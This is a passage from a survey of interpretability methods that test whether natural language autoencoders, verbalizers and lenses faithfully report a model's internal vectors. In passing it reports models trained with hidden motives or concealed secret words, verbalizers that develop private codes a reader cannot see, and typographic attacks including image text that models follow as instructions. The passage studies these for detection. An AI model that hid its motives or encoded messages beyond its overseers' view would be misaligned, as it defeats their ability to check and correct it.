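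Anthropic also tested whether NLAs help to investigate a model that researchers had deliberately trained to have a hidden motive. An automated investigator with an NLA but no access to the training data found the motive in 12 to 15% of attempts. Without an NLA, it succeeded in under 3%.

### Starting from false descriptions

The warm start uses Claude's guesses, so an NLA might mostly repeat what Claude would have guessed. Another team tested this later in 2026 by using Anthropic's published code to train NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model. They changed only what Claude wrote for the warm start.

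The first tests added irrelevant text to the guesses. In one version, every guess ended with a sentence declaring that Carthage must be destroyed, a phrase associated with the Roman senator Cato. By the end of the warm start, the verbalizer reliably added this sentence to its descriptions. Reinforcement learning removed it completely within the first 100 of about 780 training steps.

In another version, Claude worked a love of Carthage into the descriptions themselves, for example by comparing a list of shops to the city's trading networks. This was also short-lived. After 100 steps, 9% of descriptions still mentioned Carthage, and after 200 steps 0.6% did. At the end, the team found two mentions in 1,000 descriptions, neither of them affectionate. (One was about Carthage College.)

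The likely reason is that descriptions are limited in length, here to 150 tokens. A remark that is the same for every activation doesn't help reconstruct any of them, and it takes up space that more useful words could fill. So training on reconstruction removes some false or irrelevant text.

Then the team had Claude write descriptions that were false but still related to the text. One text advertised a workshop on *arpilleras*, a Latin American textile art. Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the fourteenth century, and invented a list of materials. But it correctly quoted the last word of the text, "wheat", as it nearly always did.

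To check the resulting NLAs, the team had Claude Opus 4.8 grade the NLAs' claims about 1,000 new texts. The team calls a claim "plausible" if it is true of the text, because nobody can be certain whether it is true of the activation.

| | Ordinary warm start | False warm start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
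| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The NLA that started from falsehoods ended up explaining 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for the ordinary NLA, even though 99.3% of its claims were implausible. Reinforcement learning made it slightly more truthful, but it remained far less truthful than the ordinary NLA.

The ordinary NLA's training results are an equally serious problem for using reconstruction accuracy as a test of truth. During reinforcement learning, its reconstruction score (FVE) rose from 0.61 to 0.70, while its share of plausible claims fell by almost two thirds.

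A description can also be wrong about the text but faithful to the model, if the model misread the text. Misreading can't explain figures this low, though, because a competent language model wouldn't get almost everything wrong.

The experiment used a single fairly old model and 20,000 documents, a fifth of the number in Anthropic's configuration. Even the ordinary NLA wrote far less accurate text than the one for Opus 4.6, so a larger model with more data might recover better from a bad start. However, the Opus NLA had an FVE of only 0.61. Scores for different models aren't strictly comparable, but here again the NLA with the lower score wrote the truer text.

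### True fragments or a code?

How can a text that is almost entirely false be enough to rebuild an activation? The team proposes two explanations.

One explanation is that a few true fragments account for nearly all of the reconstruction accuracy. An NLA description typically ends with a paragraph about the last token, and even the false descriptions got that token right. For a text about exercise that broke off at "exer", both NLAs' descriptions quoted the fragment correctly, but most of the rest was invented. Earlier work had found that deleting the last paragraph ruins the reconstruction, while deleting the other two barely affects it. The team also trained an NLA on only the last paragraphs of Claude's guesses, and it reached an FVE of 0.67.

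The other explanation is that the false statements work as a code. Claude made them up in response to particular texts, so they weren't random. Suppose it tended to mention Portuguese villages when the text was about crafts, and Roman generals when the text was a recipe. The reconstructor could then learn to associate Portuguese villages with crafts, so a false statement about them would still help it reconstruct the text.

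Both explanations could be true at once. The last-paragraph experiment shows that an NLA can score highly without false statements, but not that the reconstructor ignores them when they are there. Deleting the false paragraphs from the finished descriptions and measuring the loss would help show whether it does.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found evidence for both mechanisms in different settings. On a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, Dingeto replaced 1,517 specific claims, one at a time, with false alternatives. Only about 2% of the replacements made the reconstruction noticeably worse. Paraphrasing a description barely lowered the score, but hiding its content words lowered it drastically. The reconstructor therefore seems to depend on the general subject and hardly at all on individual facts. The 2% is a lower bound, however, because the method isn't very sensitive.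 In a control test, reconstruction picked out a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time.

Dingeto found codes in a much simpler setting, where a program generated short texts by filling in the blanks of a template, so the true content of every activation was known exactly. In all five standard training runs, the reconstructor came to depend on false words. One code used a word for a detail that the model hadn't yet read when it produced the activation. The activation couldn't have contained that detail, so the word must have encoded something else.

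To confirm that these were private codes, Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with one that had never trained on this verbalizer's descriptions. A word that helped the original reconstructor through its ordinary meaning should help the new one too. The share of coded words that mattered to the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while the true claims mattered about as much as before.

Codes of this kind predate NLAs and first appeared in images. CycleGAN, an image model from 2017, learned to turn aerial photographs into maps and back. It could restore details that the maps didn't visibly show because it had encoded them in the maps as a nearly invisible pattern.

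Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had also looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, which is good evidence against a code that depends on exact wording. But it doesn't rule out a code made of false statements, because a paraphrase or translation of "Portuguese fishing villages" still mentions Portuguese fishing villages. An independent reconstructor, as in Dingeto's experiment, or a check of the facts is needed to detect that kind of code.

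The score is also easy to manipulate. In a small language model, Dingeto replaced a true word in a description with a false one, choosing whichever false word kept the score highest. This avoided about 87% of the drop in score that a false word would otherwise have caused.

### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that false details are not the only problem. To rebuild an activation, a text has to identify it, much as an address identifies a house, but it doesn't have to explain what the activation does inside the model.

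Their example is a description that contains two claims: that an activation responds to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that this is the model deciding to soften bad news. If the list of words is enough to locate the activation, deleting the second claim leaves the score unchanged. Replacing it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only as far as the new words moved the rebuilt vector, whether or not the new claim was true.

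They contrast this with tests that change the model's internal state. When Claude Haiku 3.5 has to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a feature for Texas becomes active before it answers "Austin". Researchers replaced that feature with one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". If Texas had played no part in the answer, the test would have shown it. Reconstruction can't do this, because "the state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" identify Texas equally well, and only the former hints at how the model reached its answer. (This is the difference between information being present and being used, applied to descriptions.)

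Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested a related prediction on a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The test used the reconstructor to turn competing descriptions into vectors, then chose the description whose vector was closest to the real activation. It chose the activation's own description in all 320 comparisons with descriptions of other conversations, but in only 60.2% of comparisons with copies of that description in which one claim was changed, such as "trademark" to "copyright". Chance is 50%, and the 95% interval, based on 35 conversations, is 47 to 73%.

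The geometry explains why a single false claim costs so little. The rebuilt vector was already about 22 degrees away from the real activation. Changing one word moved it by another 1.6 degrees, but almost exactly sideways, neither towards the activation nor away from it. For a sideways move, the new error follows from

cos(new error) = cos(old error) × cos(move)

which gives cos 22° × cos 1.6° = 0.9268, or an error of about 22.06 degrees. The error therefore grows by only 0.06 degrees, which is also the average that Denamganaï measured for false claims. Rewording a description without changing its meaning added 1.78 degrees, about 30 times as much. Under this score, a true description in different words looks worse than a false one in nearly the same words.

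Accurate reconstruction doesn't seem to depend on a hidden code in the wording. When an outside model rewrote the descriptions, the reconstructed vector typically moved only 2.1% as far as it did when a description was replaced with one from another conversation.

These results fit the argument, but the reconstructor may be better at recognizing true claims than the 60.2% suggests, because Denamganaï had to assume that the NLA's original description was true. If most specific claims by small NLAs are false, many of the comparisons were between two false claims, with no true one to pick. All the claims were also about the conversation, so the experiment didn't test claims about what an activation does, which are Šekrst and Geld's main concern.

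Parts of their argument also seem too strong. They say an explanatory clause that adds nothing to the reconstruction is "riding free". But the sentence about Carthage also added nothing, and training removed it within 100 steps. When space is limited, a false clause that survives is more likely to be one that helps the reconstructor, either because it is partly true or because it works as a code.

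Their reading of Anthropic's deletion experiment is also debatable. They argue that if the score measured truth, deleting a related false claim would matter no more than deleting an unrelated one. But a related false claim is usually partly true. For example, a claim that names the wrong Korean chronicle still conveys that the text is about Korean history, and the reconstructor may be using that information.

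In the steering experiments, editing the description changed what the model did. Šekrst and Geld correctly point out that this evidence comes from the model's behaviour, not from the reconstruction score, so it doesn't answer their objection. The rabbit experiment, for example, would be just as convincing if nobody had calculated an FVE.

### Better scores, better descriptions?

Reconstruction and useful descriptions may still be related. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tracked both during the training of 12 NLAs for the language model Qwen3-8B. They measured usefulness with tasks that have known answers, such as finding a word that a model had learned to conceal, or using descriptions of the activations a book produced to work out when it was written.

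Every measure improved sharply in the first 100 training steps. After that, reconstruction continued to improve, and the NLAs kept getting better at revealing secret words and at detecting concepts that the researchers had added to the activations. But they got worse at dating books and at naming a method the model might have used to solve a mathematics problem. Better reconstruction was therefore a fair guide to usefulness only early in training.

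Bazzani and Mossing suggest that words that help reconstruction may crowd out words that would help a reader. Quoting the text is one example. They trained a version that receives the activations of 12 consecutive tokens, and on average it copied 11.2 tokens in a row from the original text, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. A reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens of the text, with no description, reached an FVE of 0.64. A description can therefore be true and score well by repeating what the model has just read.

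To make NLAs more accurate, they also trained a version that receives activations from 28 layers instead of one, along with a summary of activations at earlier tokens. For the last 50 training steps, it also gets a reward for claims Claude judges true and a penalty for claims Claude judges false. This final phase made the claims substantially more accurate. Its only clear drawback was that the NLA became worse at detecting added concepts.

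Rewarding truth throughout training worked less well because the descriptions became vague. For a notice about a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as prizes, the standard NLA invented a student organization at Berkeley and a club at Loyola in Chicago. The NLA trained for truth from the start described an academic event, probably at a university, which is correct but would also fit many other texts.

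These changes hardly improved the descriptions' ability to show whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. When Bazzani and Mossing tested this on Qwen3-8B, neither the new inputs nor training beyond the first 100 steps helped. They suspect that a single activation contains little information about what the model would have done without the hint. If so, an NLA could describe the activation perfectly and still not explain the answer.

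### Describing the difference between two activations

An NLA can also describe the difference between two activations, which leaves out whatever they have in common. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tested this on four models with word analogies such as king − man + woman. They did the arithmetic on the words' activations and gave the result to an NLA trained only on ordinary activations.

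The description named the expected answer (here, "queen") 80 to 87% of the time, and almost never mentioned the subtracted word. The NLA's association of the answer with "woman" doesn't fully explain this, because in the analogies where "woman" or its equivalent never led to the answer on its own, the combined vector still did so in 77 to 82% of descriptions. For these vectors, then, the text depends on the vector as a faithful readout should. The check needs no reconstruction score, because the right answer is known in advance.

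They then subtracted a model's activations from those of a copy that had learned to conceal a secret word. The NLAs recovered the word for most such copies, even from unrelated prompts. Two of the successes are doubtful because the NLAs often mentioned "book" and, less often, "song", whatever the secret was. Further training on differences, with a reward for naming the right word, raised the average recovery rate for new secret words from 9.2 to 35.8% in Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 5.9 to 10.0% in a Google Gemma model.

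The NLAs did less well when the difference was a broad change in behaviour. Three copies of Qwen2.5-7B had learned to give harmful advice, for example about risky investments, and an automated investigator tried to work out what had changed. Its reports averaged 2.67 out of 5 with NLA descriptions, 3.55 with the best competing method, and 1.80 when it could only question the models. Some of the NLA descriptions mentioned the investments, but nearly all the descriptions opened with a remark about genre, such as "Blog-style article tone". The investigator mistook this recurring remark, a pattern the verbalizer had learned in training, for the main finding.

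## Does the text report the model's view or only the input?

For most photographs, the text alone can't show whether it reports the model's view or only the input, because a correct caption and a correct report of the model's view use the same words. Suppose a model is right about the main object in 95 of 100 photographs. A captioner that describes every photograph correctly, with no access to the model's vectors, will agree with the model's view 95 times. A readout that depends on the vectors but gets one in ten wrong will agree only 90 times, so it will score lower on agreement than the captioner.

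Only the five photographs that the model gets wrong can show that the captioner describes the input rather than the model's view, as in the earlier example of the fox that the model represents as a dog. Researchers can create such cases, for example by teaching a model invented facts or sticking a misleading label on an object.

### Answering from a rebuilt input

The most direct test of this problem uses text-only models. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li and colleagues define privileged information as what someone can learn from a model's internal vectors but not by prompting the model. They tested whether verbalizers report such information or recover only the input and supply the rest themselves, as in the earlier example of Alice's country.

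The experiments covered two kinds of verbalizer. Patchscopes inserts a single activation into an ordinary prompt and needs no training. LIT (latent interpretation tuning) trains the verbalizer on questions and answers about activations, and gives it the activations of every token in the text. The questions came from six collections of facts that earlier studies had used to show that verbalizers work. In the main tests, the verbalizer and the model under study were both versions of Llama 3.1 8B.

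For comparison, an ordinary Llama answered the same questions from the text, without any activations. In a further test, a separately trained model rebuilt the text from the activations, and an ordinary Llama answered from the rebuilt text:

| Question | LIT, from activations | Ordinary model, from the text | Ordinary model, from the rebuilt text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country | 79% | 82% | 82% |
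| Country a food comes from | 45% | 58% | 59% |
| Position an athlete plays | 66% | 59% | 58% |
| Sport an athlete plays | 84% | 76% | 76% |
| Company behind a product | 67% | 67% | 68% |
| Constellation of a star | 41% | 43% | 42% |
| Average | 64% | 64% | 64% |

On average, access to the activations made no difference. LIT did better on the two questions about athletes, which could reflect privileged information. But an answer counted only if it appeared within the first 20 tokens, which penalizes the ordinary model because it tends to be wordier.

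Patchscopes averaged 38%, even though it had one attempt for each of the model's 32 layers and needed only one correct answer. With a single attempt, it averaged about 10%. The method also isn't very stable, since running the same experiment in a different order on the hardware raised the 38% to 49%. Rebuilding a text from a single activation is harder. For example, a phrase about moving into Pizza Hut Park was rebuilt as one about the Emirates Stadium. Even so, an ordinary model answering from these rebuilt texts averaged up to 31%.

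These results don't prove that the verbalizers reported only the input. When both models know that the United States uses the dollar, a verbalizer gives the same answer whether it reads the fact from the activations or supplies it from memory, so these questions can't be used to distinguish the two.

### When the two models know different things

To separate the two sources, Li and colleagues invented 72 people with six facts each, such as their country and favourite board game. They trained the model under study on 500 short texts about each person, but didn't train the verbalizer on them. The verbalizer then had to answer questions about these people from the model's activations. There were three versions of the facts:

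| Version | Example | LIT, country | LIT, board game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts that suit the name | Mohammad Aziz, from Pakistan, likes cricket | 72% | 42% |
| The same facts, shuffled | Mohammad Aziz, from France, likes skiing | 3% | 1% |
| Invented names and facts | Gravos Brixuna, from Veloria, likes Zephyrball | 0% | 0% |

The verbalizer apparently reached 72% by guessing from the names. When the facts were shuffled so that they no longer suited the names, its answers matched the original facts more often than the shuffled ones, even though the model had learned only the shuffled ones.

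Li and colleagues also ran the reverse test, teaching a set of invented facts to the verbalizer but not to the model under study. A faithful verbalizer should then have nothing to report, but LIT's answers matched the invented facts 27% of the time and Patchscopes' answers 37%, averaged over the six facts. When both models had learned the facts, the averages were 24% and 35%. Some of these matches will be lucky guesses, since each question had at most ten possible answers. But whether the model under study had learned the facts made no visible difference.

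Better training seems to help. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained verbalizers on about a million examples of more varied tasks, including predicting the words just before or after the ones that produced the activations. They then tested the verbalizers on their own set of 100 invented people with shuffled facts. Accuracy rose from about 5% without this training to about 14% with it for three openly available models, and reached 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. A name gives no clue to shuffled facts, so at least part of this accuracy probably came from the activations.

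So verbalizers can convey privileged information. Natural language autoencoders also did this when they recovered secret words. But Karvonen and colleagues warn that their verbalizers often produce wrong guesses and aren't trained to express uncertainty. So a reader can't tell from the wording which answers came from the activations.

### The apple labelled "iPod"

The best-known image of this kind is a photograph of a green Granny Smith apple with a label reading "iPod". The label is a typographic attack, which is text added to a picture to mislead a model about what the picture shows. In *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*, Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues (2022) examined the photograph with unCLIP, a system that includes a decoder trained to generate images from CLIP's image vectors. The decoder offers a way to read a vector without words.

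CLIP chose between three names for the object:

| Picture | "Granny Smith" | "iPod" | "Pizza" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain apple | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Apple labelled "iPod" | 0.02% | 99.98% | 0% |
| Apple labelled "pizza" | 94.33% | 0% | 5.66% |

By this measure, the "iPod" label left almost no sign of the apple. But when the decoder generated pictures from the same vector, most showed apples and none showed an iPod.

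The percentages make the change in the vector look larger than it probably was. The ratio between 99.98% and 0.02% is about 5,000 to 1. At CLIP's maximum scaling factor of 100, that corresponds to a difference in cosine of only

ln(5,000) / 100 ≈ 0.085

For example, the labelled apple might have a cosine of 0.22 with "Granny Smith" and 0.305 with "iPod". The label only has to raise the cosine with "iPod" slightly above the one with "Granny Smith", which it can do without removing any information about the apple.

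The decoder instead has to draw a picture that could have produced the whole vector. An ordinary photograph of an iPod wouldn't produce a vector with such a strong apple component, but a photograph of an apple with writing on it might. This is probably why the two readouts disagree, although Ramesh and colleagues only call the result surprising and don't test an explanation.

The apples could also have come from the noise used to start the drawing. To draw variations of a photograph, the paper's usual method starts from noise recovered from that photograph and then adds randomness. If the researchers did this for the labelled apple, some of its appearance could have reached the drawing through the noise rather than through CLIP's vector. Starting from fresh noise would rule this out.

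Given the three names, CLIP classifies the object as an "iPod". A search such as PEZ would probably also find "iPod", because it maximizes the same cosine that the classification uses. However, the drawings suggest that the vector still contains information about the apple. Neither readout gives a belief in the fuller sense that Herrmann and Levinstein describe, since a belief should stay coherent across different ways of asking. It would be more faithful to report that the vector records both an apple and the word "iPod", and that the word scores higher in CLIP's comparison.

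Misleading labels remain a problem for newer models. *QuISE* (2026) describes how researchers extended these attacks from CLIP to vision-language models that write answers, and to text in a picture that a model follows as an instruction. On the SCAM benchmark, misleading text lowered the accuracy of 99 vision-language models by 26% on average, according to *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots. This average doesn't show how the best current models perform.

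*Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) looked for the cause inside CLIP's image encoder, which many VLMs use, and identified components that mainly encode written words. Intervening on these components, without retraining, made CLIP better at classifying labelled objects and several VLMs better at answering questions about pictures with misleading text. This shouldn't have worked if the label had erased the information about the object, so the result supports the idea that the vector still contains information about the apple.

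### Reading image vectors through the output vocabulary

A VLM passes its image vectors through a language model, so the language model's own output step can turn them into words. Normally, a matrix W_U converts the vector at the last layer into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same matrix to a vector h from any layer:

p = softmax(W_U · norm(h))

Here norm rescales the vector as the model would before its output step, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Applying this to the vector for one patch of a picture gives the words the model would be most likely to write if it stopped processing there.

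Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations*, applied the logit lens to LLaVA-1.5 and another VLM, InstructBLIP. For each object, they took the highest probability its name received at any patch and layer. This "internal confidence" was generally higher for objects in the picture than for absent ones. It also distinguished real from hallucinated objects in the models' captions better than the probability with which the model wrote the word, improving average precision by 22% for LLaVA and 47% for InstructBLIP. A hallucinated object's name may therefore come more from patterns the language model learned from text than from the image vectors.

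But the logit lens gives readable words for only a minority of patches. *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) compared it with two other methods on 15 VLMs. Averaged over models and layers, the logit lens gave a suitable word for 24% of image vectors, and looking up the nearest input word gave one for 32%. The paper's own method, also called LatentLens, compares each image vector with the vectors that words have inside real sentences, taken from about three million captions. It gave a suitable word for 68% of image vectors, so the earlier methods had greatly understated how readable the vectors are.

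These percentages still measure agreement with the picture. GPT-5 judged whether at least one of five words fitted the marked patch or something elsewhere in the image. If a model mistook a fox for a dog and the lens correctly returned "dog", GPT-5 could mark the vector as unreadable.

### Words from the first layer

Feucht, Krojer and colleagues (2026), in *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics*, found another way to read image vectors while studying how VLMs read text in images (optical character recognition, or OCR). They placed random English words on photographs, asked four VLMs to transcribe them, and looked for the attention heads responsible. An attention head copies information from some positions in the input to others, and each head has its own matrices that determine what it copies.

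Disabling the 10% of attention heads that contributed most to the right word left the models unable to transcribe. Disabling the same number of random heads did less damage. These OCR heads also handle more than writing. In Qwen3-VL-8B, forcing them to attend to a bird's wing made the model write "feathers".

Forcing the heads to attend to one patch after another is slow, so Feucht and colleagues combined them into a single matrix:

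L = Σ W_O W_V, summed over the OCR heads

For each head, W_V picks out information from a vector and W_O writes it back into the model's main stream of vectors. The verbalization lens reads an image vector h by multiplying it by L and then applying the logit lens to the result.

The verbalization lens works from layer 0, where the image vectors have just entered the language model. At that layer, it gives "cloud" for a patch of cloud and "pathway" for a sign with that word on it, while the plain logit lens gives mostly noise. The researchers also used it to detect whether pictures contained an object, such as a backpack. It was almost perfect at nearly every layer, while the plain logit lens separated the two groups of pictures clearly only in late layers. Linguistic information is therefore present in the image vectors from the start, in a form that a fixed matrix can extract.

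The lens was only slightly better than the plain logit lens at showing where an object is. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the overlap between the area it marked and the object's true outline averaged 0.19 out of 1, compared with 0.16 for the logit lens. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the models store some general information about a picture at arbitrary positions. A word at one patch may therefore describe something elsewhere in the picture.

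### Objects that the image lacks

Hallucinated objects are useful test cases for all these readouts because the picture and the model's answer disagree. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) produced such cases in *MissingBench-Verified* by erasing an expected part of an object, such as an aeroplane's engines, from 118 photographs. They asked ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whether the part was clearly visible, visible but hard to see, or not visible.

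With the original photographs, the models recognized that the part was present 93 to 98% of the time. When the part was missing, they correctly answered "not visible" only 44 to 75% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest score, but most of its wrong answers were "hard to see", and it called the missing part clearly visible in only 16% of cases. Telling the models that an object detector had found nothing usually helped only a little. GPT-5.2, for example, improved from 58 to 64%.

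Guo and colleagues conclude that the models are "deep-down convinced the missing object is actually there". The models' answers don't establish this. The image vectors may record an engine, or they may record a bare wing that the language model overrides because aeroplanes have engines. A faithful readout of the vectors would include "engine" only in the first case, though the model gives the same answer in both.

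Ren, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *NoLan*, tried to answer this question for LLaVA-1.5. They took yes-or-no questions about objects that the model had answered wrongly and tested whether its CLIP encoder alone could answer them correctly, by comparing each picture with the phrase "A photo of a" followed by the object's name. The encoder was right 83% of the time, so they attribute most hallucinations to the language model.

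Their other figures make this doubtful. They also report a precision of 83.7% (the share of "present" verdicts that were right) and a recall of 98.3% (the share of present objects that the encoder found). Together, the three figures determine roughly what happened in every 1,000 questions, assuming that the terms have these usual meanings:

| | Encoder: present | Encoder: absent |
|---|---|---|
| Object really present | 803 | 14 |
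| Object really absent | 156 | 27 |

LLaVA's errors were therefore mostly missed objects rather than hallucinated ones. When the object was absent, the encoder was right only 15% of the time. Answering "present" to every question would have scored 82%.

Their comparison of the model's predictions with and without the picture is better evidence. The divergence between the two was 1.20 when LLaVA answered correctly and 0.46 when it didn't, so the picture had less influence on the wrong answers. For a picture of Snow White with six dwarfs, for example, a larger version of LLaVA gave the number as "seven" with or without the picture. Even a correct answer may not depend on the picture. *Mirage Probes* (2026) discusses VLMs that confidently answer questions about images they haven't received, and are often right.

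A probe meant to detect the model's view should therefore be trained to predict what the model outputs rather than what is in the picture. *Causal Decoding for Hallucination-Resistant Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) trains a classifier on LLaVA's internal vectors to predict which objects LLaVA mentions in its description. Such a probe can correctly predict that LLaVA mentions an object even when that object is absent from the picture.

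### Changing an ant into an iPod

Another way to make the picture and the model's view disagree is to leave the picture alone and change the vectors. Feucht and colleagues did this by running their lens backwards. The lens turns a vector into a word, so an approximate inverse of L turns a word into a direction among the image vectors. To replace one concept with another in an image vector a, they used

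λ = (a · v_old) / ‖v_old‖²

a′ = a − λ v_old + α λ v_new

Here v_old is the direction for "ant" and v_new is the direction for "iPod". λ measures how much "ant" the vector contains, and α sets how much "iPod" to add for each unit of "ant" removed. If λ is 2 and α is 4, the edit subtracts 2 times v_old and adds 8 times v_new. Where there is no ant, λ is close to zero and almost nothing changes. They applied the edit at every layer and every image position.

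Qwen3-VL-2B then described a close-up photograph of an ant as showing "an iPod resting on a green plant stem". It described the iPod as having a glossy, reddish-brown finish, apparently taken from the ant. Qwen3-VL-8B described a tractor as a revolver "creatively modified" to look like a car, which accounted for the wheels and driver still in the picture.

The editing experiment is much stronger evidence about the model than a plausible caption. If the readout for a picture of an ant is "ant", the word may come from the picture, the decoder prior or the model's vectors. In the editing experiment, the photograph and the question stay the same and neither suggests an iPod, so the change in the answer must come from the change in the vectors. The experiment could also have failed. If the lens had found directions that correlate with objects but that the model doesn't use, moving the vectors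 along them should have made little difference to the answer or produced nonsense.

The result also held in tests on 256 photographs, where edits based on the lens worked better than edits that used the output vocabulary's vectors directly. According to a language model's grades, the new descriptions stayed coherent and kept most of the unrelated details.

However, the edits worked best when α was greater than 1, and the ant example used α = 4. The researchers suggest that the new concept has to overpower traces of the old one that the lens doesn't capture. So the experiment shows that the model responds to a strong "iPod" signal in this direction, but not that the direction holds everything the model normally uses to recognize an iPod or an ant.

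Removing a concept without adding another is a more direct test of what the model relied on. Jiang and colleagues did this by subtracting an object's text vector from the image vectors. In LLaVA, the edit removed 86% of hallucinated objects from the captions but only 7% of real ones. They infer that hallucinated objects are more weakly represented. The model evidently has other information about real objects, so a word may be a correct readout even if the edit fails to remove it. Hallucinated mentions may also be so fragile that almost any disturbance removes them. Edits in random directions would test this.

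An edit can also change a model's probabilities without changing its answer. *DARE to Mitigate Hallucination* (2026) measured the gap between the scores of the true object and the hallucinated one, before and after text-based edits. The edits changed the probabilities of many tokens but barely changed this gap, so the model often made the same choice. Removing "iPod" would show that it is what misleads a VLM about the labelled apple only if the model then answered "apple", not if "iPod" just became a little less likely.

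## Which controls expose an artifact?

Several controls together can show which words of a readout depend on the image's vector, though no single control exposes every artifact. A readout of a photograph can't be checked against an original text, as it can in the known-caption tests, so the researcher changes one thing at a time and compares the resulting texts. The objects mentioned should stay the same with a new random seed but change when the vector comes from a different picture.

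### Seeds, starting tokens and lengths

The easiest control is to repeat the search at least ten times on the same image vector, with new random starting tokens each time, and count how many runs contain each word. The experimenter should decide beforehand which words count as the same, such as "dog" and "terrier", because grouping words afterwards makes agreement easy to find. Further controls are to repeat the runs with starting tokens from an unrelated text, and with half or twice as many token positions. A word that turns up in only one or two runs, or only in long prompts, is probably an artifact.

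It also helps to record the final cosines. If two runs reach nearly the same cosine and only one produces a prompt containing "velvet", you can't tell from the cosine whether "velvet" belongs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper, recommends reporting the whole set when several incompatible explanations fit equally well. For a prompt search, that means publishing all ten prompts, not just the best one.

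Agreement between runs doesn't prove that a word came from the picture. Runs with the same starting words can agree because those words remain after optimization, as in CoOp, and even runs with different starting words can agree because some tokens raise the score for almost any picture.

### A model with random weights

The next control erases what the model has learned by replacing its weights with random numbers. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) applied it to saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered to an image classifier. They randomized the weights all at once or layer by layer from the output down, then drew the maps again. Two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, gave almost the same maps as before, so their maps couldn't show what the classifier had learned. An edge detector, which uses no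 trained model, produced similar-looking pictures.

One way to test a readout of CLIP is to run the whole procedure on a CLIP model with random weights. If the word "dog" still appears in the readout, it came from something other than CLIP's learned weights, such as a captioner's first draft. The test is therefore especially useful for methods that start from a caption.

Optimized prompts can draw correct answers even from an untrained model. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, trained soft prompts to make BERT, a text-only model, complete facts such as a person's place of birth. The prompts got 50.8% of the facts right with the trained BERT and 19.9% with a randomly initialized one. The random model contains no factual knowledge, so its correct answers must come from the examples used to train the prompts. Most of them were the most common answer to a type of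 question, such as Antarctica, which is the correct answer to 72% of the questions about which continent a place is on.

The gap between the scores for a trained model and a model with random weights is more informative than the raw score. In *SAEBench* (2025), simple classifiers reached 94% accuracy on a trained text model's vectors and 84% on a random model's. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) found that sparse autoencoder features often get similar automatic interpretability scores in trained and random models.

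A method can pass this test and still produce artifacts. Zhong and colleagues ran AutoPrompt, an older search over real tokens, on the random BERT, and it got nothing right. But on the trained BERT, AutoPrompt's prompts for six kinds of fact made the model give the most common answer more than 95% of the time. One of them produced "bishop" for every person in the test. The search exploited its training examples, but it could do so only with a trained model.

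*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) describes two further problems. Pure noise passes a randomization test because it changes completely whenever anything changes. Gibberish that differs with every seed would pass for the same reason. A faithful map can also fail, because when only the top layers are randomized, the lower layers still respond to the same parts of the picture and the map should stay partly the same. Randomizing the whole model avoids the second problem, and the seed test catches the noise.

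### Meaningless labels

A trained decoder or probe may score well because it has learned the task itself, rather than because the vectors contain the answer. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, check for this with a task that a probe can only memorize. Their real task was to name each word's part of speech from a text model's vectors. In the control task, each word in the vocabulary gets a random label and keeps it wherever it occurs. They define

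selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity (the difference between the two scores) of 26.0. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The network could memorize almost any labels, so its score on the real task is weaker evidence about the vectors.

One control for a probe of sofa colour is to assign each kind of object a fixed random colour label, so that every sofa is "red" and every lamp "green", and train the same probe again. If it does nearly as well, the original probe may have succeeded by recognizing objects and memorizing their usual colours.

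The labels in a control task have to fit the shortcut that the researcher suspects. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, presents control tasks as a baseline for probes but describes them only as random labels for the inputs. If the labels followed no pattern, no probe could predict them for new inputs, and every probe would look selective. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), for example, probes predict whether transplanting an internal state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognizing the position. One control therefore shuffles the real labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control. For sofa colours, the researcher would shuffle the labels only among sofas.

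For soft prompts, this control and the random-weight test can give opposite verdicts. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, compared a learned soft prompt with two ordinary probes on part-of-speech labels in GPT-2:

| Method | Trained model, real labels | Random model, real labels | Trained model, meaningless labels |
|---|---|---|---|
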